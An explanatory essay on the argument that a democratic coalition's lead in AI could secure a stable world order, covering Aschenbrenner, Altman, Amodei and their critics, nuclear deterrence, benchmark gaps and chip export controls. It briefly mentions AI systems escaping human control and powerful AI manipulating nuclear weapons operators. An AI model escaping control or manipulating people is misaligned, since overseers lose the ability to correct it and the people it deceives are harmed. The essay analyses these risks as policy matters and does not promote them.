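# The case that a democratic coalition's lead in AI could secure a stable world order, and the replies to it

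## The claim, its authors and the terms it uses

Between 2023 and 2025, some AI executives, researchers and advisers to the US government argued that the safest course is for democracies to develop very powerful AI first. The full claim is that if a coalition led by the United States reached the most powerful AI well ahead of China and other authoritarian rivals, it could slow down at the dangerous moments and make its own systems safe. It would also be strong enough to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Its rivals would see that they had lost and accept terms for a peaceful order, which the coalition could make generous.

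Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the most complete version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays. He predicts that AI will outdo people by the end of the decade and pull the great powers into a race for it. In the chapter on that race, he calls a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies the main hope, and "perhaps the only" one.

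### Why a lead would bear on catastrophe in general

The claim goes further than the ordinary foreign policy aim of keeping one's own side ahead, because it offers one remedy for several different dangers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which disputes the claim, sorts those dangers into rival states racing for dominance, terrorists and other rogue actors using AI as a weapon, and AI systems escaping human control. A coalition far enough ahead might deal with all three. It would have less reason to cut corners if no rival were close behind. With enough power over everybody else, it could also keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and shut down a careless laboratory before that laboratory lost control of an AI system.

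An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of an early winner. Suppose that ten projects around the world each have a one per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for twenty years is then 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. Suppose instead that a single coalition runs a one-off risk of 10 per cent and, if it succeeds, eliminates all the other risks. The chance is then 90 per cent. So even somebody who thinks the coalition's own programme is quite dangerous might prefer an early winner. But the comparison depends on the size of that one-off risk, which hurrying to be first may increase.

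Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is weapons. He expects AI to produce new means of mass death, some cheap enough for terrorist groups. He thinks it plausible, for instance, that North Korea's bioweapons programme is held back mainly by having few top scientists, a limit that millions of AI researchers would remove.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty as the alternative and dismisses it, drawing on a comparison with Cold War arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who secretly built more would have gained little. If they had cut to almost none, a cheat could have overpowered everybody. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to hold back AI would resemble the second case, because if a few months' lead decides the contest, the temptation to break out is too great for any bargain to last. A treaty would look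 much more realistic if the gains from cheating took years to arrive and other governments could see them coming.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. According to MeriTalk, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counts AI as AGI only if it matches people in all cognitive domains. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critical look at Aschenbrenner's forecasts, requires only that AI can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from these different definitions. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

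The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that follows once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make AI more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. He thinks hundreds of millions of AGIs doing research could make that decade of progress in a year or less.

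In this argument, a lead is the time by which one side's best AI is ahead of its rival's. It is measured in months because each month matters more when progress is faster. If a decade of progress took one year, a two-month lead would be worth about twenty months at the old pace.

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips supply. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) put the growth in training compute at a factor of one hundred million over ten years. Chips are physical objects that a few countries make, so governments can withhold them. The main instrument is export controls, which here means the limits the United States places on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

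A decisive advantage is superiority so great that its holder could defeat or disarm every rival without suffering unacceptable harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", a lesser advantage that a state might gain through AI. That state could subdue its adversaries in most contests, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from the worst attacks. Only a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance as well, would leave rivals wholly at its mercy. A coalition with subnuclear dominance could still win wars and influence negotiations, but it could not dictate terms to a nuclear power.

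Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction, any nuclear attack would bring a nuclear response, so neither side gains by attacking first. The threat is believable only if a country could still retaliate after the enemy's best opening attack, an ability that strategists call a secure second strike. Undetectable submarines and mobile missile launchers provide it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI might take it away, through sensing that reveals submarines underwater, systems that pinpoint every mobile launcher, and missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survive the first attack. No lead in AI, however long, is decisive while a rival keeps its second strike. A lead that threatens to remove that ability also gives the rival a reason to act before losing it.

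### The argument as a chain of premises

Set out in order, the claim needs each of the following to be true.

1. The democracies can win a lead in AI and keep it, against both theft and a determined effort to catch up.
2. The lead yields overwhelming power, up to a decisive advantage over states with nuclear weapons.
3. The lead buys time, and the coalition spends that time on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines a delay of six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or a large share of compute diverted to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.
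4. Rivals who can see that they have lost accept a settlement, and believe that the winner will honour it.
5. Those rivals do not strike first, whether by sabotage or by preventive attack, which is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.
6. The winner stays democratic, although it holds more power than any government before it.

A more crushing advantage makes a rival more likely to accept terms once beaten, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack before the coalition gains that advantage. Time spent on safety also shortens the lead. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He expects the incentives for first strikes to be tremendous at the outset, and he says that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush dissent. His answer depends heavily on the size of the lead. A two-year lead would give the coalition room to manoeuvre,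 but a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, and he thinks the coalition would then race.

### Who argued what, and when

The wish for a lead in AI is older than the safety argument for one. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, delivered its final report in 2021. In the report's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari wrote that investment in AI based on American values would let the United States and its allies go on shaping the world for the good of all. President Biden's national security adviser made the wish for a lead a doctrine on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that Washington had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

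Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, the equipment for making them, and supercomputers. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories making logic chips of advanced design at 16 nanometres or below would presumptively be refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justifies the rules by China's weapons programmes, its military planning and its surveillance of its own citizens. These are ordinary concerns of military rivalry and human rights policy, and the idea that a lead would also protect the world from AI itself came from elsewhere.

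Part of the case came from two proposals of spring 2023, neither of which depends on beating China. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published one of them in the *Financial Times* in April. He imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would work on what he called God-like AI. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and nothing would leave the Island for commercial use until its makers had proved it safe. His model was Cern, the particle physics laboratory that many governments run together. Hogarth thought China was probably in no position to race ahead, given the controls on chips.

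Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, followed in Politico on 8 May with *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the US government to run the project. A week later he gave the details in the foundation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Officials would compel the leading companies to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety, and the riskiest training runs would have to take place in secure, government-owned data centres. Outside scientists would get access to large models to study how they work.

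Hammond wanted the government to build models far beyond what companies could afford, so that it could learn their dangers years before companies built similar ones. He did not want to slow AI development. He estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had cost at most $200 million to train, and that the original Manhattan Project had cost $24 billion in today's money. He admitted that his project might set off a runaway superintelligence, but preferred to find that out under controlled conditions.

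Hogarth and Hammond would both concentrate the most dangerous work under guard and put legal limits on everyone else. Their proposals contain much of the later argument but lack a rival, which Aschenbrenner added. OpenAI had dismissed him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was dismissed for showing outside experts a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He released his essays on 4 June and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside them, so he had a financial stake in his forecast. He also predicted, and favoured, a government effort to build AGI, which he called the Project.

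Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument to general readers in a *Washington Post* article, "Who will control the future of AI?", on 25 July 2024. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, quotes its central passage, in which Altman argues that either the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits around the world, or authoritarian states use it to entrench and extend their power, and "there is no third option". Altman warned that such states, once ahead, would force companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons.

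He asked for a US-led coalition and four lines of action:

- better security against the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI) and training data;
- far more data centres and power plants;
- clear rules on chip exports and on foreign investment in AI;
- new international institutions.

Altman's argument assumes less than Aschenbrenner's. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a decisive advantage, only the ordinary influence that comes from owning technology others want to use. It also suited OpenAI, which needs a great many data centres. His claim that there is "no third option" is slightly at odds with one of the institutional models he named, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). That model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included the Soviet Union from the start.

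In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would take the lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that joined. He hoped the democracies might turn their superiority into a "durable advantage", in a passage reprinted in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay* (North, 2025). The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month, in *The Hopium Wars*, that machines would be the only winners of an AGI race between the United States and China. On 19 November the congressional commission made 32 recommendations, the first of which was a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI.

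On 4 December, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged Washington to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most capable AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of its four authors. Three months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others. It warns against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported on 6 March 2025 in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. The paper argues that rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The two positions are closer than they look, because Schmidt and his co-authors on the later paper still want the West at the forefront of AI; they object to pursuing a monopoly.

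The Trump administration issued an AI Action Plan in July 2025, but at the end of the year the US still lacked, on one expert reading, a strategy of the kind these writers were debating. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, published by the RAND Corporation, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) found that relatively little attention was going to a comprehensive national strategy for AI. They expect AI to divide nations into stronger and weaker ones, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts think.

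## How a lead in AI is supposed to become overwhelming power

A lead in AI is at first only a lead in software. It gives a coalition power over other states only if someone uses the software to develop better weapons and builds them in large numbers before rivals have anything similar. Aschenbrenner sets out the steps in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

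### From research to armed force

The process starts with AI research because an AI system could do the whole job without a laboratory or a robot. A researcher at an AI company reads papers, thinks of experiments, runs them on a computer and interprets the results. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips in use by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and that these AI researchers would soon work at least ten times as fast as humans.

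But a million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster, because new ideas need testing, testing needs compute, and the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers would. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck. He guesses that researchers who made fewer mistakes and chose their experiments better could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips, and his estimate of a tenfold acceleration depends on that guess. James Bradbury, a friend of his, pointed out that academic machine learning employs tens of thousands of people who contribute little to progress at the leading companies, presumably because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other problems and could not see what the companies had learned. He accepts that partial automation would help much less,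 and that systems that did 90 per cent of the job might only triple the pace.

The coalition would then use its superintelligence for research in other sciences, including weapons research. Aschenbrenner expects a billion automated scientists and engineers to do a century's worth of research within years. He admits that robotics might slow this down, but he thinks the problem is the robots' software rather than their hardware, so AI researchers would fix it with a delay of a few years at most. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, and the economy might grow by 30 per cent a year or more. Regulation and public resistance would slow growth in the civilian economy, but military competition might force governments to remove such obstacles to arms production.

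The result would be forces that no older military could fight, with millions of missile interceptors, billions of drones and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Aschenbrenner compares the mismatch to a modern army facing a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets. He also says the first superintelligent systems could disable an enemy's forces by hacking, even before any robot factory exists.

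Apart from the shortcut, each step is likely to take longer than the one before it, because the work moves from computers to laboratories and then to factories. A lead of a few months might therefore be large in AI research but trivial in manufacturing.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The US-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, although attackers normally want three to five times the manpower of entrenched defenders. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20- to 30-year lead in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He infers that a lead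 of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

If military research moved at ten times its old pace, a two-year lead would equal about twenty years of research at the old pace, and a three-year lead about thirty. A one-year lead would equal only about ten, so the low end of his range requires research to move more than ten times as fast as before.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it appears from the casualty figures. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking its own cities. The war is therefore little evidence of how a nuclear power would fare, and the powers that matter most to Aschenbrenner's argument have nuclear weapons.

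The coalition's advantage in 1991 also came from equipment it already owned and crews who had trained with it. The F-117 stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad had first flown ten years earlier, and many of the American units had spent years preparing to fight the Soviet army. About five weeks of bombing had also worn the Iraqis down before the ground attack began. If the coalition had only designed its better weapons by 1991, it would have gone to war with its old ones. So the comparison holds only if the leader in AI can also field its inventions while it is still ahead.

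### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. He expects the same advances in sensing and missile defence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, along with tiny drones to sabotage weapons on the ground and robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Parts of this claim predate the debate about superintelligence. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the US foreign policy institute FPRI, argued that AI and other advanced technologies were giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

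Amodei is more guarded in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He imagines powerful AI as a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and says he is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against it. Such a country might find ways to detect submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it is.

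Amodei also describes ways a nuclear deterrent could survive and still fail to help. An aggressor might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no point at which a nuclear response made sense. Or it might invade with drones, betting that the victim would not start a nuclear war in response.

His argument is about defence. He worries that an autocracy will use AI against democracies, and a government can reasonably prepare for that even if it thinks its deterrent will probably hold. A government planning to disarm China would need to be nearly certain that China's deterrent would fail, because even a small chance that the attempt fails puts several of its own cities at risk. Doubt about deterrence is therefore a good reason not to fall behind in AI, but it does little to show that getting ahead would bring a decisive advantage.

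Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, made the case for the nuclear deterrent in an interview with 80,000 Hours. To overcome it, an attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications through which leaders order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They think AI would help with each, but all three would remain very hard.

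**Submarines.** Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for submarines, which is getting harder as the ocean gets noisier and submarines get quieter. AI could help by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection. He calls that improvement evolutionary and considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

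Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least twenty years. He argues that making a detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms, a trade-off no algorithm fully avoids. He adds that Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect than American ones, so they stay close to home, where their own aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain in those waters than off a distant enemy's coast, so they may do more to protect the submarines than to expose them.

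Both studies cover technologies that people can already describe, and they draw on public information. Governments may know more. Horowitz (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission about China's undersea modernisation, including an initiative called Transparent Oceans. He called his conclusions tentative because so little about the subject is public.

**Mobile launchers** look more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can process, and AI is well suited to picking out a familiar vehicle in that data. According to Lalwani and Winter-Levy, AI could greatly shrink the area that an attacker has to search and strike. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, netting over roads and faster driving, and none of them requires AI as good as the attacker's.

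A missile defence system has under 30 minutes to track and hit objects that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors fired at them. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Aschenbrenner points to the Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies intercepted a reported 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. Those defences protected a small country against non-nuclear missiles. If even one per cent of a large nuclear attack got through, it could destroy several cities.

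**Command systems.** Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. But states keep separate backup networks, and some prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may instruct the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. A Lawfare reply to Aschenbrenner adds that nuclear arsenals may be hard to interfere with because they are technically simple; the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment.

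An attacker also has to succeed almost everywhere at once, and it can't rehearse. If a rival hides 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survives. In practice the failures would probably cluster, since a decoy that fools the system once may fool it many times. Submarines make the problem worse because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure.

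The proponents have a good reply to part of this, which is that the methods can make up for each other's failures. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that better missile defence would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike. In the same example, suppose that each launcher has one missile, and that the attacker has only a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher but can shoot down nine in ten of the surviving missiles. No missile then gets through about 61 per cent of the time, which is better than the attacker would do with 99 per cent accuracy and no defence. These odds are still terrible for a government that wants to avoid losing a city, but they look better to nuclear strategists who favour "damage limitation". These strategists think that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes threats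 more believable.

The proponents' main answer is that AI could speed up research. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could upset the balance by the mid-2030s. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers would have expected at the end of its life. At that rate, Stefanick's twenty safe years would shrink to two.

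But that conversion applies only to the parts of his forecast that depend on the pace of research. Faster research would not make the ocean quieter or move Chinese submarines away from their own coast. It would help only if it produced a new way to detect them, and nobody knows whether one exists. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. A reasonable reading of the evidence is that nuclear deterrents would probably survive the improvements experts can foresee, and that no one has good grounds for confidence about whether they would survive superintelligence.

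### Deployment, copying and industrial weight

Even if the weapons are possible, armed forces have to buy them and learn to use them. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, many of whom saw adoption as decisive. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". Missile defences take years to build, and rivals can watch the work and adapt.

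Aschenbrenner would answer that robot factories shorten production and that hacking needs no factories. He could also reply that if both sides take five years to field a new weapon, the leader still fields it first, by the same margin as before. Slow deployment would then delay the advantage without necessarily shrinking it. But the delay gives the rival warning and time to attack or prepare defenses, and digging tunnels and building decoys may take less time than building the weapons they defeat.

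Some uses of AI would give no such warning. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. Rivals could see a network of sensors being built across the ocean for years before it worked, but they would not see new software being run on old satellite images.

Copying is a more serious problem for the claim, as Aschenbrenner largely concedes. Few countries produce the most advanced models, but Pruet and colleagues observe that many groups are not far behind. Aschenbrenner rejects the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that stolen secrets would be of little use without the practical know-how to apply them. He thinks that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training projects, and that somebody could explain the missing algorithms to them in a one-hour call. If China stole the weights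 of an automated AI researcher, it could start an intelligence explosion of its own. His forecast of overwhelming power therefore depends on preventing such theft, and he considered security badly inadequate when he wrote.

Amodei argues that copying might not be enough, because each generation of AI can help design the next. Whoever is ahead when AI can build its successor autonomously may pull further ahead while others are still copying the last generation, which he calls a "runaway advantage". In January he thought this point might be only one or two years away. He also argues that defences against drones and cyberattacks will require comparably powerful AI, so a country without it could not simply buy protection.

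That argument conflates a lead in time with a lead in capability. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, it reaches the leader's present level in six months, however fast both are moving. While progress accelerates, the gap in capability grows even if the gap in time stays the same. When progress slows, the rival catches up. Aschenbrenner accepts that algorithms must eventually run into limits. So a runaway advantage may well be temporary unless the leader also lengthens its lead in time, for instance by withholding chips, or uses its superiority to stop the rival before the gap closes.

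In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson expects the first country to reach advanced AI to receive benefits spread over many years, and to suffer accidents and disruption along the way. A country that adopts AI later but manages those problems better could overtake it. This is plausible for economic competition, but less plausible if the leader disarms its rivals within the first year or two.

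Weapons also need minerals, electricity, factories, trained people and transport. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects to Amodei's later statement that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He replies that one country might have the best model while another has more robots and uses AI in more of its factories. A lead matters militarily only if it creates a specific ability that the other side cannot counter.

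The objection is awkward for Aschenbrenner because he rates China's industry highly. He says that in a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expects it to outbuild the United States if it tries. His answer is that self-multiplying robot factories would make existing industry unimportant. An economy growing 30 per cent a year would be about fourteen times as large after ten years, enough to overwhelm a rival growing at an ordinary rate, but only 14 per cent larger after six months. Unless growth is far faster than that, gaining industrial superiority would take a lead of years, and the rival would also have to fail to build robot factories of its own during that time.

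A richer country cannot always make a poorer one obey, either. Winter-Levy notes that the economies of the United States and South Korea are together about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still cannot make it give way on matters it cares about. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Aschenbrenner points to older cases, such as Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards. Aschenbrenner credits their technology and diplomatic cunning. But Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox was killing the people he fought.

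### When a lead of months would be enough

In the Gulf War chapter, Aschenbrenner says a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. Months might then separate AI at roughly human level from AI far better than people. For such a short lead to be decisive, several conditions would have to hold that are not needed for a lead of two or three years.

Military technology would have to advance much faster than he assumes elsewhere. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress, and armies five years behind in technology have often fought well. Progress would have to be forty times as fast to reproduce the twenty-year gap of the Gulf War in six months. Or a single breakthrough could matter more than the average pace. Pruet and colleagues distinguish a world in which AI improves gradually as developers add resources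 from one in which its abilities jump. Short leads matter much more in the second world, because one side may have a crucial ability while the other has nothing like it.

The breakthrough would also have to work through existing equipment, since six months is too short to fill an ocean with sensors or build a national missile defence. That leaves mainly cyberattack and intelligence analysis, perhaps with a limited number of drones. The rival would have to lack manual backups and simple countermeasures that it could put in place in that time. If it kept even one missile submarine at sea, the leader would have to be able to stop it from firing or be willing to accept the damage.

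Finally, the leader's government would have to recognise the advantage, believe in it and act on it while it lasted. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and chose not to use it to disarm the Soviet Union. With a lead of several years, a coalition could test its weapons, build them in quantity and show its rivals that resistance was hopeless. If the lead were only a few months, the coalition would have to use an untested capability quickly or lose its advantage.

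## How large the lead is, how it is kept, and whether it would be spent on safety

In late 2026 the best American models were probably six months to a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. That is well short of the two-year lead Aschenbrenner thinks would be healthy, but longer than the two-month lead he fears. The estimate is rough because the gap depends heavily on which test is used.

### Measuring the gap

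*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous benchmark-watcher scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure a lead. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best. Analysts can calculate only the backward-looking gap from past results, but the forward-looking gap matters more to a government that hopes to have a new capability to itself for a while.

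The longest record comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one scale. It estimates each test's difficulty along with each model's ability, so a model can have a score without taking every test. By this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

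Those figures run to the end of 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released that December, scored 144.6, slightly below the 144.9 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April, so it was between seven and eight months behind. But such scores have a margin of error of about three points either way. The best American score rose by only about seven points between April and November, so a three-point error corresponds to roughly three months of progress.

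In the first half of 2026 the gap seemed to close. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anybody can download and run it). By Moonshot's own account, it beat OpenAI's newest model on 19 of 35 benchmarks. Using a provisional Epoch score, scaling01 estimated that it was about five months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI similarly found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. But scaling01's trend lines also projected that China would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released it to selected partners in April. That is about twice the five-month gap estimated for Kimi K3.

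On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only a month and a half behind. If the trend on that index held, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. More than half of the index consisted of agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, which scaling01 thinks measure everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

The trend did not hold through the autumn. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that no Chinese model was in the Artificial Analysis top ten on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points, up from four in January. Some of the widening comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But the best American score also rose by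 seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one.

Percentages have circulated more widely in the press, but they are harder to interpret because a gap in test scores shrinks as both sides approach full marks, even if the gap in time does not. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 6 per cent in June, 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the year before. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent, also a record low.

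The late-November estimates given in months are larger. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months. Amodei wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). None of these measurements covers models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had been using Mythos Preview since February. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so strong partly because American companies were holding back their best work.

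### What the months are worth

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can do was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that pace continues, a two-month lead would mean that the leader's AI could do tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival's. With a 12-month lead the tasks would be about 10 times as long, and with a 24-month lead about 100 times.

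The best public models that METR tested could do tasks of up to 27 hours. On the same trend, a rival's models could do tasks of about 18 hours if it were two months behind, less than three hours if it were one year behind, and about 16 minutes if it were two years behind. These numbers depend heavily on the pace of progress. If task length doubled every seven months, a one-year lead would mean that the leader's models could do tasks only about 3.3 times as long as the rival's.

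The factors are not ratios of military power. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that can write programs ten times as long is not necessarily ten times better at finding submarines. A model that succeeds half the time is also far more useful in programming, where one can test the result and try again, than in a disarming strike.

The factors also leave out how many copies of its models a country can run at once. This depends on its chips, and it could differ greatly between two countries with equally good models. Measuring a lead in months may therefore understate the advantage of a country that has slightly better models and much more compute.

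### How the leader keeps its lead, and how it leaks

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, sets out the reasoning at length. It argues that developers need compute to train models, serve customers, and run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so more compute should produce better methods as well as bigger models.

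China cannot yet make enough chips of its own. It lacks the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company roadmaps, that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Huawei's share could fall even while its output grows quickly. If Nvidia tripled its output in a year and Huawei increased its own by half, Huawei's share would halve. The comparison also covers only one company on each side, and it does not measure how much compute Chinese developers can use, because they use American chips too.

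They get some of those chips by smuggling. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Other developers rent chips. According to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import. Current American export controls don't prevent this, because they cover the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Anthropic wants Washington to close that gap, spend more on enforcement, and restrict the tools and maintenance that keep Chinese chip factories running.

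Export controls do not protect a model from theft. The weights of a finished model are a computer file, and a thief who copies the file needs only enough chips to run it. Methods are even harder to guard than weights because employees remember them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that American companies had a year or two to tighten their security, and he wants the government to take charge partly because of the danger of theft.

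A rival can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate, but customers can lie about who they are. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill against this kind of copying. Anthropic asks for a law that makes it clearly illegal and for rules that let American companies share information about suspicious accounts.

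Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. scaling01 observes that the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the advantage of following companies that have already shown what works, or training aimed at popular benchmarks.

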